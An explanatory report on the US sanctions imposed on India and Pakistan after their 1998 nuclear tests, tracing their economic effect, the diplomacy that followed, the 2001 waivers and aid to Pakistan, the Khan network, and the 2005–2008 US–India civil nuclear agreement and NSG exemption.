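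The Pakistani government had forecast growth of 6 percent for the year from July 1998 to June 1999 and later reported 3.1 percent. The finance minister, Ishaq Dar, blamed the sanctions for the gap. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a forecasting company, expected only 1.6 percent. The U.S. International Trade Commission concluded that the American sanctions had done little harm, citing growth of 5.4 percent in 1998. That figure probably describes the fiscal year that ended in June 1998, a month after the tests, for which Morrow and Carriere give 5.3 percent. If so, it is almost useless for judging the effect of the sanctions.

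### Why the estimates are so far apart

The two estimates for India, $320 million and $4.2 billion, measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that either study is wrong. The smaller figure is lost national income, while the larger is money that investors and lenders did not send, most of which would eventually have left India with interest or profit. By missing that money, India lost only what it would have earned by using it, minus what it would have paid for it. The $4.2 billion also includes money kept away by investors' other worries that spring, so it is best read as a ceiling on the amount the sanctions kept away in that quarter.

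For Pakistan, the disagreement is over which losses to attribute to American sanctions. The trade commission's staff reasoned that the United States had been a minor source of aid, trade and investment, so American sanctions alone were unlikely to have done much. That reasoning is correct but incomplete. Japan made its own decision to cut aid, and Pakistan's freeze on bank accounts was its own mistake, but Washington had organised the opposition to new lending, and the loss of the IMF loan frightened off private lenders. Pakistan's leaders had to deal with all these losses together, so Morrow and Carriere come closer to measuring the punishment Pakistan experienced. Their evidence is weaker on how much of the damage came from the sanctions and how much from a decade of bad economic management, which had already left Pakistan dependent on the IMF.

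### What the two countries were told to do

On 6 June 1998 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1172. It condemned the tests and told India and Pakistan to carry out no more. It also called on them to:

- stop developing nuclear weapons and the ballistic missiles that could carry them, and refrain from deploying the weapons;
- stop making fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in bombs;
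- join the NPT and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 without delay or conditions;
- keep weapons technology from reaching other countries;
- resume talks on their disputes, including Kashmir.

The Council set no penalty for refusing and no deadline.

The State Department's own list of goals, published on 18 June with the details of the sanctions, included many of the same points. Both countries were to stop testing nuclear weapons and missiles, not deploy either, sign the CTBT at once, stop making fissile material for weapons, help negotiate a treaty banning its production, tighten export controls, and reduce tensions with each other. The list did not include joining the NPT or dismantling the bombs they already had.

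Some Americans thought even this shorter list was too ambitious. Richard Haass and Morton Halperin, both former National Security Council staff members, argued in *Our Misguided South Asia Nuclear Policy* (Brookings, 1998) that hope of a non-nuclear South Asia was "quixotic", because the two countries could not unlearn what the tests had taught them. They wanted Congress to let the president waive most of the sanctions and keep only the bans on technology useful for missiles and bombs. Like Senator Lugar, they feared that economic pressure would destabilise Pakistan. They also thought sanctions were not needed as a lesson to others, because they expected both countries to suffer anyway from the expense of an arsenal, lost investment and, for India, a longer wait for a permanent seat on the Security Council.

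### The Talbott talks

Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, negotiated for the United States. From June 1998 he met repeatedly with Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister who became foreign minister that December, and separately with Pakistani officials led by the foreign secretary, Shamshad Ahmad. Talbott concentrated on the CTBT, fissile material, limits on missiles and deployment, export controls, and talks between India and Pakistan. Singh was willing to discuss all of these, but he maintained that India needed a minimum deterrent and would decide for itself how large it should be.

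Talbott's best opportunity for a deal came in September 1998, when both prime ministers spoke at the UN General Assembly. India's Atal Bihari Vajpayee said his country did not want to delay the CTBT's entry into force beyond September 1999. Pakistan's Nawaz Sharif said Pakistan would join by then if nobody was coercing it.

The White House's *Easing of Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (7 November 1998) gave these promises as a reason for Clinton's first waivers. It also credited both governments with halting tests, committing to stricter export controls, joining talks in Geneva on a fissile material treaty, and reopening their dialogue. Clinton hoped that relief would encourage them to go further by ending fissile material production and limiting nuclear-capable missiles and aircraft. He also raised the possibility of a presidential visit after more progress.

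*Feasible deals with India and Pakistan after the nuclear tests* (1998), an article in *Asian Survey*, considered three ways the bargaining might end. The United States could lift the general economic sanctions if India and Pakistan joined the CTBT. It could settle for cooperation with the treaty's organisation and more openness about export controls. Or American companies could wear the sanctions down without any real agreement, which is closest to what happened.

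Neither India nor Pakistan had signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) by the end of September 1999. On 13 October the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against ratifying the treaty, which Clinton had signed in 1996. He could hardly insist that India and Pakistan accept a treaty the Senate had rejected. On 14 October the Senate passed the open-ended sanctions waiver. Clinton visited both countries in March 2000, although neither had signed.

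### The score

In the table, "met" means that both governments did what was asked and still do.

| Demand | Result | India in 2026 | Pakistan in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop testing | Met | No test since May 1998 | No test since May 1998 |
| Sign the CTBT | Refused | Has not signed | Has not signed |
| Join the NPT (Security Council only) | Refused | Outside the treaty | Outside the treaty |
| Stop making fissile material for weapons | Refused | Still makes it | Still makes it |
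| Help to negotiate a ban on making it | Partly met | Says it supports talks | Has blocked talks since 2009 |
| Not deploy nuclear weapons or test missiles | Refused | Has missiles with a range above 5,000 km and nuclear-armed submarines | Has missiles with a range of about 2,750 km |
| Control exports of sensitive technology | Partly met | Has had a specific law since 2005 | Has had a specific law since 2004 |
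| Reduce tensions, including over Kashmir | Partly met | Fought Pakistan in 1999 and 2025 | Fought India in 1999 and 2025 |

The moratoriums on testing are the clearest success, though each government declared its own and could end it at will. The CTBT cannot enter into force until India, Pakistan and several other countries, including the United States, ratify it.

The partial successes amounted to little. The Geneva talks on fissile material began in August 1998, lapsed within weeks and have never produced a treaty. Pakistan says that a ban on new production would make India's lead in stocks permanent. It passed its export law only after investigators had exposed A. Q. Khan, the head of its enrichment programme, for selling nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Vajpayee and Sharif met in Lahore in February 1999 and promised to reduce the risk of nuclear war, but by that summer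 their armies were fighting at Kargil.

India and Pakistan both tested new missiles in April 1999, five months after Clinton eased the sanctions. By early 2025, outside analysts estimated that India had about 180 nuclear warheads and Pakistan about 170.

### How much credit the sanctions deserve

It is hard to show that the sanctions produced even the halt in testing. India announced on 13 May 1998, the day Clinton imposed them, that it had completed its planned series of tests. Two days earlier it had offered to consider accepting some of the CTBT's obligations. India may have taken both steps to soften the foreign reaction, and the threat of sanctions could have influenced it. But the sanctions had not yet hurt its economy, and its scientists said they had the data they needed. The evidence that sanctions mattered is a little stronger for Pakistan, which was already short of foreign currency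 when it declared its moratorium on 11 June. Later, the prospect of losing the American waivers gave both governments another reason to maintain their moratoriums.

American officials claimed few results from the sanctions. The Commerce Department judged that its export controls had expressed displeasure and added weight to American diplomacy. Morrow and Carriere quote three reasons Talbott gave for the sanctions in November 1998: the law required them, they would discourage other states from testing, and they kept faith with countries that had given up the nuclear option. None of these reasons depended on India or Pakistan conceding anything. Morrow and Carriere declined to judge the effect on policy because the sanctions had ended too soon for a fair test.

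That caution is reasonable for India, where the gradual restriction of development loans had barely started. It is less convincing for Pakistan, where the pressure was severe by July 1998. The United States and its partners had real leverage over Pakistan and chose to reduce it by letting the IMF rescue go ahead. The White House said this was a response "only to Pakistan's financial emergency".

A default could have brought down the government of Pakistan, which had just tested nuclear weapons, and Washington would not take that risk to get a signature on the CTBT. To qualify for the rescue, Pakistan had to agree to a credible economic reform programme and deal with the problems facing its independent power producers, many of them foreign-owned. In December 1998 the United States also settled the old dispute over the undelivered F-16s, paying Pakistan $324.6 million and promising $60 million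 worth of wheat.

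## Why did the United States rehabilitate Pakistan after September 2001?

The United States lifted its sanctions on Pakistan in the autumn of 2001 because it was about to go to war in Afghanistan and needed Pakistan's airspace, ports and intelligence. Pakistan had made no new nuclear concessions. President Bush waived the last nuclear sanctions on both Pakistan and India, and five weeks later he signed a law that let him send aid to Pakistan's military government.

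### Three layers of sanctions

The nuclear sanctions on Pakistan had accumulated since 1979: the Symington penalty for its enrichment plant, the Pressler penalty for possessing a bomb and the Glenn penalty for testing one. General Pervez Musharraf's coup of October 1999 had triggered a separate ban on American aid.

Pakistan was also behind on its debts to the US government, which totaled $2.38 billion at the end of 1999. One law cut off aid to countries more than six months late with their payments, though the president could waive it. A stricter law applied after twelve months, with no waiver. By March 2001 both laws applied to Pakistan, according to Rennack. Each of the three layers of sanctions blocked most aid on its own, so lifting one would have achieved little.

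Bush began with the nuclear sanctions, which Congress had given the president the power to waive in 1999. His order of 22 September, the White House's *Waiver of Nuclear-Related Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (2001), attached no conditions. According to Wagner's *Bush Waives Nuclear-Related Sanctions on India, Pakistan*, the order immediately let American companies sell Pakistan military spare parts again and let the United States support its applications for World Bank loans, despite the coup.

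On 24 September the US ambassador in Islamabad signed an agreement to reschedule $379 million of Pakistan's debt, enough to clear the overdue payments.

The sanctions imposed over the coup were harder to remove, because Bush needed either an elected government in Pakistan or a new law. Senator Brownback, who had sponsored both earlier waivers, introduced a bill on 25 September. His draft would have let Bush send aid and arms to India or Pakistan for two years, whatever other laws said, if Bush judged this important to the fight against terrorism. The Foreign Relations Committee limited the bill to Pakistan and let Bush waive only specific restrictions. The Senate passed it on 4 October and the House on 16 October. A House aide told Wagner that since the attacks Congress had wanted "to give the administration what it asks for."

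U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107-57* (2001), which Bush signed on 27 October, lifted the coup ban outright for the fiscal year that ended in September 2002. For the following year, Bush could waive the ban if he certified that doing so would help Pakistan return to democracy and was important to the fight against terrorism. The law also exempted Pakistan from the debt sanctions, and it set no conditions on nuclear weapons. Congress kept renewing the waiver, and Bush kept using it, until Pakistan elected a civilian government in 2008.

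A few members of Congress were uneasy. *Bush Authorized to Lift Sanctions on Pakistan* (Wagner, 2001) reports that Gary Ackerman, a New York Democrat and longtime supporter of India, backed the bill with "serious reservations". He expected Pakistan to use any American arms against India, and he did not want the waiver to suggest that democracy no longer mattered.

### The money and the Entity List

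Without waiting for the new law, Bush used a special power to override aid restrictions and released $50 million on 28 September and another $50 million on 16 October. These were the first payments in a $600 million package. The other $500 million came from the emergency spending law he had signed a week after the attacks, which also provided $73 million for security on the Afghan border.

The United States also backed a $135 million IMF payment to Pakistan and more than $1 billion in World Bank and Asian Development Bank projects, according to a memo from Secretary of State Colin Powell quoted in the Deccan Herald. Washington had held up this kind of lending in 1998 to punish Pakistan. By mid-November 2001, planned American aid had risen from about $75 million to well over $1 billion, according to a cable from the US embassy in Islamabad published by the National Security Archive (2010).

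Some restrictions on technology survived. In a fact sheet of 28 September, *Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (2001), the State Department told exporters that the waivers had not changed the Entity List. But three days later the Commerce Department cut the list, leaving 20 Pakistani and four Indian organisations and their subsidiaries, where there had once been hundreds.

Khan Research Laboratories, which ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment, stayed on the list. But the department would now consider each application to sell the laboratories a controlled item on its merits, and normally approve sales of ordinary goods.

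Washington also kept separate two-year sanctions on Pakistani bodies that had dealt in missile technology, denying them American export licences and government contracts. It had imposed these on the defence ministry and the space agency in November 2000, and on the National Development Complex, a state missile developer, on 1 September 2001. The October law made only the 2000 sanctions easier to waive, and Washington lifted part of those on the defence ministry in November 2001. The sanctions on the Complex ran their full term.

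### Would the sanctions have gone without the attacks?

The United States would probably have lifted its sanctions on India even without the September 2001 attacks. The Bush administration wanted closer ties with India and disliked the sanctions from the start. Christina Rocca, its nominee to run South Asia policy at the State Department, told senators in May 2001 that "the sanctions have to go." In June Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, pointed out that neither India nor Pakistan had given up its nuclear programme under pressure, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *South Asia Sanctions Under Spotlight* (2001).

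By late August, officials planned to start work with Congress in early September. They hoped to announce relief for India by the time Bush met Prime Minister Vajpayee in New York in the week of 24 September (Yerkey 2001). The waiver came on 22 September.

Comparative Connections' *Visible to the Naked Eye*, a review of relations between the United States and India in 2001, argues that without the attacks Washington could still have been debating the sanctions on India at the end of the year. State Department experts wanted to ease them over four or five months. Senator Biden wanted India to take further steps on non-proliferation before Congress repealed them permanently. On 6 September the US ambassador to India was still promising full consultation with Congress. So the attacks brought India relief some months sooner and perhaps spared it some bargaining. India's finance minister, Yashwant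 Sinha, thought the waiver made little difference to the economy because, apart from some defence supplies, the sanctions had "no meaning".

A White House official had said in June 2001 that the administration would lift the sanctions on India and Pakistan together "if we can", and Powell said after the attacks that he had decided weeks earlier to recommend lifting some of them. The administration might therefore have lifted the nuclear sanctions on Pakistan within a year or so even without the attacks.

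But the coup and debt sanctions would still have blocked most aid, and there is no sign that Bush planned to lift them. State Department spokesman Richard Boucher said in June that the coup sanctions would stay until Pakistan had an elected government. Wagner reported in *Washington to Sanction China, Pakistan for Missile Cooperation* that the administration was adding sanctions ten days before the attacks, after a Chinese company had sold missile parts to the National Development Complex. Wagner also found that uncertainty about what to do with Pakistan had been delaying relief for India.

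The declassified cables show how quickly this changed. On 12 September Armitage told Mahmoud Ahmed, the head of Pakistan's main intelligence agency, that his country faced a "stark choice" between standing with the United States and standing against it, according to the National Security Archive's *Secret U.S. Message to Mullah Omar* (2011). The next day he handed over seven demands. They included:

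- blanket rights for American aircraft to fly over Pakistan and land there;
- access to naval ports, air bases and border areas;
- intelligence;
- an end to fuel and recruits for the Taliban, the rulers of Afghanistan, whom Pakistan had long supported;
- a break with the Taliban if they went on sheltering Osama bin Laden.

None of the seven American demands concerned nuclear weapons. Musharraf accepted them on 14 September "without conditions", and Bush signed the sanctions waiver eight days later. On 23 September Powell called the waiver a signal that "we will stand by our friends who stand by us" (State Department's *Bush Lifts Sanctions Against India, Pakistan* (2001)).

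Pakistan's nuclear weapons also influenced both sides of the bargain. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Lifts 1998 South Asia Sanctions* (2001) reports that Musharraf, in a televised speech on 19 September, listed the country's "strategic nuclear and missile assets" among his four main reasons for cooperating. He claimed that India wanted to harm those assets and was offering Washington its bases in the hope of having Pakistan declared a terrorist state.

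Pakistan's nuclear weapons made the United States reluctant to let the country collapse. American experts worried that a war in Afghanistan could topple Musharraf and leave nobody reliably in charge of the warheads. George Perkovich, a specialist on South Asia's nuclear weapons, asked whether commandos might have to remove them by helicopter. In 1998, a similar fear of collapse had led the United States to let the IMF rescue Pakistan.

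Powell insisted that non-proliferation still mattered. He told Bush in November that he had warned Musharraf not to read the waiver as "a green light to further nuclear or missile procurements". Washington could do little to enforce the warning, because it had just given up most of its means of pressure and needed Pakistan's help every day.

### The Khan network

In October 2003 American and European agencies diverted a ship, the BBC China, that was carrying parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges to Libya. Libya renounced its weapons programme in December and gave inspectors its documents, which included a design for a nuclear warhead. The supplier was A. Q. Khan's network, which had also sold centrifuge technology to Iran and North Korea.

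Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004 and took all the blame. Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Khan remained under house arrest until a court freed him in 2009, but Pakistan never let American or IAEA investigators question him in person.

Whether Khan acted alone mattered under American law. Grimmett notes that the waivers granted under the 1999 law would lapse after a new test or certain other nuclear offences, including knowingly giving a non-nuclear country weapon designs for use in making a bomb. If Bush had found that the Pakistani state was behind the sale to Libya, the Glenn sanctions would apparently have come back. Bush accepted Pakistan's account that the state was not behind it. Many outside analysts doubted that Khan could have shipped heavy equipment abroad for years without help from the army, which guarded his laboratories.

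Bush said that Musharraf had promised to share what he learned about Khan's network. In April 2004 the United States and its partners secured UN Security Council resolution 1540, which requires every country to outlaw the supply of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to terrorists and other private groups. The United States had sanctioned Khan Research Laboratories in 2003 over a missile deal with North Korea, but it did not sanction Khan and his associates until January 2009.

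Powell announced in Islamabad in March 2004, six weeks after the pardon, that Pakistan would become a "major non-NATO ally", and Bush made it official in June. The status gives a country easier access to surplus American equipment, military research projects and loan guarantees for buying arms, but it does not commit the United States to defend that country.

Khan made most of his sales to Iran and North Korea in the late 1980s and the 1990s, before the waivers of 2001. Pakistan spent years of that period under heavy American sanctions, which did not stop him, so the waivers are not to blame for his network. They matter more for what happened after the network was exposed. The United States had a stronger complaint against Pakistan in 2004 than in 1998, because the harm had spread to three other countries, but it responded by raising Pakistan's status. In return it got an end to Khan's known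 operations, some information, and continued help in Afghanistan.

### Twenty billion dollars

From fiscal year 2002 through 2010, the United States gave Pakistan nearly $20 billion in civilian and military support, not counting covert aid, according to Congressional Research Service figures published by the Federation of American Scientists (2011). That averages about $2.2 billion a year, roughly four times the aid that the first President Bush froze in 1990. Part of the total reimbursed Pakistan for the cost of supporting American operations, so it was closer to payment than to aid. These reimbursements made up about $1.5 billion of the $4.3 billion total for 2010.

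Pakistan could also buy F-16s again. The United States delivered 17 new ones in the second half of 2010, at Pakistan's expense.

Congress tried again to attach nuclear conditions to aid. A 2009 law authorised $1.5 billion a year in civilian aid for five years. It also made security aid depend on an annual certificate that Pakistan was, among other things, helping to dismantle nuclear supply networks, such as by giving access to people like Khan. The Obama administration signed the certificate in March 2011 and used a waiver in later years. Washington had also signed the Pressler certificates in the 1980s, when it needed Pakistan for an earlier war in Afghanistan.

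Pakistan used these years to enlarge its arsenal. It had a few dozen warheads at most when the sanctions ended. It has since added three plutonium reactors to the one it had at Khushab in Punjab, and it has developed cruise missiles, a short-range missile for use against Indian troops, and the Ababeel, a missile designed to carry several warheads. Nobody has shown that American aid paid for any of this. But American money for Pakistan's army and budget freed Pakistan's own money for other uses, and the reimbursements alone ran to billions of dollars.

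### Pressure returns

The next cut in aid was over militant groups, not nuclear weapons. On 1 January 2018 President Donald Trump complained that Pakistan had taken $33 billion from the United States in fifteen years and given back "lies & deceit". Three days later the State Department suspended most security aid until Pakistan acted against the Afghan Taliban and the allied Haqqani network. Funds for buying American weapons had been about $240 million to $280 million a year since 2014. The Congressional Research Service's *Direct Overt U.S. Aid Appropriations for and Military Reimbursements to Pakistan, FY2002-FY2020* (2019) shows none for 2018.

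After American troops left Afghanistan in August 2021, Washington depended much less on Pakistan, and Pakistan's missile programme drew more attention. In September 2024 the State Department sanctioned a Beijing research institute for helping Pakistan obtain equipment to test rocket motors for the Ababeel and the Shaheen-3, the country's longest-range missile. The department said the equipment might also be used for larger rockets, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Imposes Sanctions On Chinese Suppliers To Pakistan's Ballistic Missile Program*.

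On 18 December 2024 the State Department sanctioned the National Development Complex, which it had punished in September 2001, along with three private companies in Karachi. The department's *U.S. Sanctions on Four Entities Contributing to Pakistan's Ballistic Missile Program* (2024) accuses the Complex of seeking test equipment and special vehicle chassis for launching missiles. The order freezes any property the four have in the United States and bars Americans from dealing with them. A day later Jon Finer, the deputy national security adviser, warned that Pakistan could eventually build missiles able to reach the United States.

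These measures are much narrower than those of 1990 or 1998. They do not restrict Pakistan's trade, its government's borrowing or its IMF loans, and a state missile developer has little reason to keep money in American banks. The Complex has built solid-fuel missiles with Chinese help since the 1990s, according to ISAS (2024), a research institute in Singapore, so the United States has little leverage over its most important supplier. The sanctions may slow particular purchases, but they are unlikely to make Pakistan reconsider the programme.

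Sanctions also did not stop relations from improving after Trump returned to office in January 2025. In March the Commerce Department added more Pakistani companies to the Entity List over nuclear and missile work. But in May, after four days of fighting between India and Pakistan, Trump announced a ceasefire and claimed credit for it. India denied that he deserved the credit, but Pakistan agreed that he did and nominated him for the Nobel Peace Prize. In June he hosted Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, for lunch at the White House. By August Pakistani goods faced a 19 percent American tariff, compared with 50 percent for Indian goods.

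In December 2025, while the National Development Complex was still under sanctions, the Pentagon notified Congress of a $686 million package to modernise Pakistan's F-16s and keep them flying until 2040. The following month Pakistan joined the Board of Peace, which Trump had set up to oversee the rebuilding of Gaza.

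## How did India go from sanctions to an exemption from nuclear trade rules?

The waiver of September 2001 ended the penalties for India's tests, but rules older than the 1998 tests still kept India from buying reactors or uranium from most of the countries that sell them. A 1978 American law allowed major nuclear exports to countries other than the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states only if they put all their nuclear plants under IAEA inspection, known as full-scope safeguards. The NSG adopted the same rule in 1992. India could not meet it without ending its weapons programme. Between July 2005 and October 2008 the Bush administration persuaded both Congress and the NSG to exempt India from the rule, and India went on making material for bombs.

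### The promises of July 2005

The ban had affected the American-built power station at Tarapur, near Mumbai, most directly. The United States stopped sending it fuel after 1980. France then supplied it until adopting the full-scope rule in 1995, followed by China, which had not yet joined the NSG. Russia, a member, sent fuel from 2001 under an exception meant for safety. It stopped in 2004 because other members objected so strongly, according to Kerr (2012), in *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, a Congressional Research Service report. India's own uranium was scarce, and its other reactors were running short too.

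On 18 July 2005 Bush and Singh (2005), in *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh*, announced a "global partnership". Bush undertook to ask Congress to change American law and to work with allies to change the international rules. Singh promised that India would:

- separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards;
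- sign an Additional Protocol, an agreement that normally gives inspectors more information and access;
- continue its moratorium on testing;
- work with the United States towards a treaty banning the production of fissile material for weapons;
- not sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it;
- bring its export controls into line with those of the NSG and the Missile Technology Control Regime, a similar group for missiles.

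The Arms Control Association's *Bush Promises India Nuclear Cooperation* described this as a break with nearly three decades of American policy. The list of what India had to do was also much shorter than the one Washington had drawn up in June 1998, and no longer included signing the CTBT or ending production of fissile material. Robert Joseph, the State Department's senior arms control official, told a House committee that the United States still wanted India to curtail production but would "not insist on it" for this deal. India's embassy described everything on the new list except the safeguards commitments as existing policy.

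Some members of Congress who wanted closer relations with India wondered why the United States had to offer civil nuclear trade. Representative Jim Leach, an Iowa Republican, suggested backing India for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council instead. Nicholas Burns, who negotiated for the State Department, told senators that India had made civil nuclear trade the central issue in the new partnership.

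### Fourteen reactors out of 22

In March 2006, India and the United States agreed on a plan to separate India's civilian and military nuclear facilities. India had 22 power reactors, built or under construction. Six were already due for inspection because other countries had supplied them, and India agreed to add eight of its own by 2014. The other eight stayed outside inspection, together with its enrichment plants, almost all its reprocessing, its research reactors and its fast breeder reactors, which can make more plutonium than they consume. India would decide for itself whether any reactor it built later was civilian.

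India therefore decided which plants counted as civilian. It kept some off the civilian list only because they shared a site with strategic work, and the uninspected reactors continued to supply the public grid. India's atomic energy chief, Anil Kakodkar, later said that India would call a plant civilian only if it benefited from foreign trade. Putting eight more reactors under inspection was still a real change, because inspectors could now check that nobody diverted their fuel or plutonium to weapons.

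### The Hyde Act

The U.S. Congress passed the Hyde Act in December 2006, after earlier versions had passed the House by 359 votes to 68 and the Senate by 85 to 12. The act let the president exempt a nuclear agreement with India from the full-scope rule. It also let him waive the cut-off of nuclear exports that India's past tests and continuing weapons work would otherwise have required. But Congress limited the waiver for tests to "actions that occurred before July 18, 2005", so a new test would still trigger the cut-off.

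This time Congress set conditions before giving relief, as it had failed to do in 1998. The president had to certify that:

1. India had produced a credible separation plan and declared its civilian plants to the IAEA;
2. India and the IAEA had finished the legal steps towards permanent safeguards on those plants;
3. they were making substantial progress on an Additional Protocol;
4. India was working for a treaty to end production of fissile material;
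5. it was supporting efforts to stop the spread of enrichment and reprocessing;
6. it had adequate export controls;
7. the NSG had agreed by consensus to allow the trade.

The first three required India to do something new, though the third required little. The Additional Protocol that India eventually signed left out most of the standard provisions and obliged it only to report its nuclear exports. Congress put its more ambitious aims, such as an early halt to fissile material production in India, Pakistan and China, in a section on policy. Bush (2006), in *Statement on Signing the Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy*, said that his signature did not mean he had adopted them.

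### The 123 agreement

Before any major nuclear trade, American law requires a "123 agreement", a framework agreement named after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that sets its terms. India and the United States announced theirs in July 2007. The *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States of America* and India affirmed that it was "not to affect the unsafeguarded nuclear activities of either Party", so India could go on using anything it had produced independently, in its military plants as well as its civilian ones.

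The agreement also gave India advance consent to reprocess used American fuel and assurances about fuel supply, both of which Washington rarely grants. India could begin reprocessing, which separates out the plutonium, once it had built a new plant for this under safeguards. The United States would support an Indian fuel reserve large enough to guard against disruption "over the lifetime of India's reactors", and if supplies still failed, it would convene friendly suppliers such as Russia, France and Britain to restore them.

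These assurances worried members of Congress because another Indian test was the most likely reason for a disruption. Under the Hyde Act, any fuel reserve was supposed to match reasonable operating needs, but Shyam Saran, Singh's special envoy on the deal, claimed that India had a right to a lifetime's supply. The State Department held that the promise covered only interruptions that were not India's fault, and Bush told Congress that the assurances were political commitments and not legally binding. Each government could therefore interpret the assurances in the way its own legislature preferred.

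### A government nearly falls

The safeguards agreement with the IAEA came next, but opposition within India delayed it for almost a year. Singh's coalition depended on the votes of communist and other left-wing parties, which thought the deal would draw India into an alliance with Washington. They withdrew their support in July 2008, when Singh decided to take the agreement to the IAEA's board. He won a confidence vote on 22 July by 275 to 256, and the board approved the agreement by consensus on 1 August.

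The text let India add plants to the inspected list one at a time. Its preamble mentioned "corrective measures" that India might take if foreign fuel supplies stopped. India never defined these, and Kakodkar called them "unspecified sovereign actions", which raised the possibility that India would withdraw reactors from inspection. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, answered that the specific clauses on termination overrode the preamble's general language. Nobody has had to settle the question, since India has not tried to withdraw a plant.

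### Why the NSG had to agree, and who objected

The NSG's guidelines do not have the force of law, and Russia had already bent them for Tarapur. The United States could physically have sold India a reactor without the group's approval. But the Hyde Act barred transfers that broke the guidelines, and officials had promised Hyde that they would not proceed without the group's consensus. India also wanted French and Russian reactors and uranium from several countries, and most of those suppliers would not sell until the group changed its rule. Any of the 45 members could block that change under the consensus procedure that Kissinger had conceded to France in the 1970s.

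The first American draft, in March 2006, would have let a member trade with India if it was satisfied that India "continues to fully meet" its commitments. By August 2008, after consulting India, the United States had replaced this condition with a promise to stay in contact. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland jointly said they had proposed amendments, and New Zealand's disarmament minister said about 50 changes had been proposed in total. Some members wanted an explicit ban on selling India enrichment and reprocessing technology, and a clause ending all supplies if India tested again.

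The members met again in Vienna on 4 to 6 September. On the second day India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, issued a statement repeating India's commitment to a voluntary moratorium on testing. Several governments later said the statement had helped persuade them, though Kerr points out that it contained no new commitment. The day before Mukherjee issued it, a spokesman for his party had said that India was ready to test "not once, not twice but a hundred times" if necessary.

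The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records that the members adopted the exemption by consensus. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, blamed "strong-arm pressure" by the United States on the six governments that had objected. Any one of them could have blocked the exemption, but it would have had to defy the United States, France, Russia and India together.

The final text, published as the IAEA's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), lets members sell India nuclear goods for use in its inspected civilian plants. It contains neither of the explicit conditions, but the objectors did get some smaller changes. PTI (2008), an Indian news agency, compared the text with the draft and found that members must now notify each other of the transfers they approve and meet if any member thinks circumstances require it. The text also describes the exemption as "based on" India's commitments,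 including its moratorium. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology remained subject to the group's existing advice to use restraint.

To win the vote of Howard Berman, the Democrat who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice promised to seek a ban on selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries outside the NPT. The objectors made their larger gain in June 2011, when the NSG adopted membership of the treaty as a criterion for such sales, which excludes India.

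Congress approved the 123 agreement within a month of the Vienna meeting, waiving a legal requirement for at least 30 days of consultation before hearings. The House voted 298 to 117 on 27 September and the Senate 86 to 13 on 1 October. Bush signed the law on 8 October, and the agreement took effect on 6 December.

### What would happen if India tested again

An Indian test would automatically end American nuclear exports. The president could restore them by finding that a cut-off would seriously harm non-proliferation or endanger American security, and Congress would have 60 days to overrule him by passing a joint resolution, which he could veto. The waivers of the older Glenn sanctions would also lapse. The United States could end the 123 agreement on a year's notice, stop trade at once and demand the return of what it had supplied. It would first have to consult India and consider whether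 the test was a response to a changed security environment or to similar actions by other countries. India could cite this requirement if, for example, China or Pakistan had tested first, but it would not prevent the United States from acting.

Other suppliers have no such obligation. New Zealand declared that a test would make the exemption "null and void", but the NSG would have to agree on a joint cut-off by consensus, so any member could block it to protect a contract. Russia has agreed to keep supplying fuel even if its nuclear agreement with India ends. American policy is to try to stop other countries from filling the gap, but the United States would have to persuade Russia and France to give up business it had helped them win.

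Even so, India now has more to lose from a test than it had in 1998, when it bought almost no nuclear goods abroad. Rosenstein (2010), in *Reassessing Nuclear South Asia*, credits the political scientist Dinshaw Mistry with the argument that the deal increases the pressure on India not to test. India has kept its moratorium on testing since the deal, but it had already done so for seven years before, so this is weak evidence that the pressure is the reason.

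### Fuel came quickly, reactors did not

France signed a nuclear agreement with India on 30 September 2008, eight days before Bush signed the law approving the American agreement, and Russia followed in December. The French company Areva sold India 300 tonnes of uranium, and Russia and Kazakhstan also began delivering uranium. Canada, which had cut off nuclear trade after India used a Canadian-supplied reactor to make the 1974 bomb, signed an agreement in 2010, and in 2015 a Canadian company contracted to sell India about 3,000 tonnes of uranium over five years. Australia and Japan, both traditionally strict about the NPT, signed agreements in 2014 and 2016.

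The fuel immediately helped raise the output of India's reactors from about half their capacity in 2008–09 to nearly 80 percent three years later. New Indian mines and mills also contributed.

American companies cared mainly about reactor sales. In September 2008 India's foreign secretary wrote to Washington that India intended to buy American reactors with a total capacity of at least 10,000 megawatts for at least two sites, but none of the reactors has been built.

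A law that India's parliament passed in August 2010 is part of the reason American firms were wary of supplying reactors to India. Under the usual international arrangement, the company that operates a reactor pays for any accident, and the firms that supplied the parts are protected. India's law let the operator recover money from a supplier whose defective equipment had caused the accident. Memories of Bhopal, where a gas leak from an American-owned pesticide plant killed thousands in 1984, made it hard for any Indian politician to oppose this. American firms feared unlimited claims, and they lacked the government protection that state-owned competitors had.

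India tried to reassure them. It signed the international liability convention in October 2010, published rules in 2011, set up an insurance pool after President Obama's visit in January 2015, and ratified the convention in 2016. General Electric still refused to build under the law. Westinghouse stayed in negotiations, but it went bankrupt in 2017 after huge cost overruns on reactors in the United States.

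The law cannot explain everything, because Russia sold India four reactors while it was in force. These are at Kudankulam, beside two that Russia had agreed to build before the NSG adopted its full-scope rule. Russia's supplier is state-owned and provides its own financing, so it could accept a risk that private shareholders would not. France, also represented by a state-controlled company, has been negotiating since 2009 to build six large reactors at Jaitapur. It still has no construction contract, largely because the two sides have not agreed on a price.

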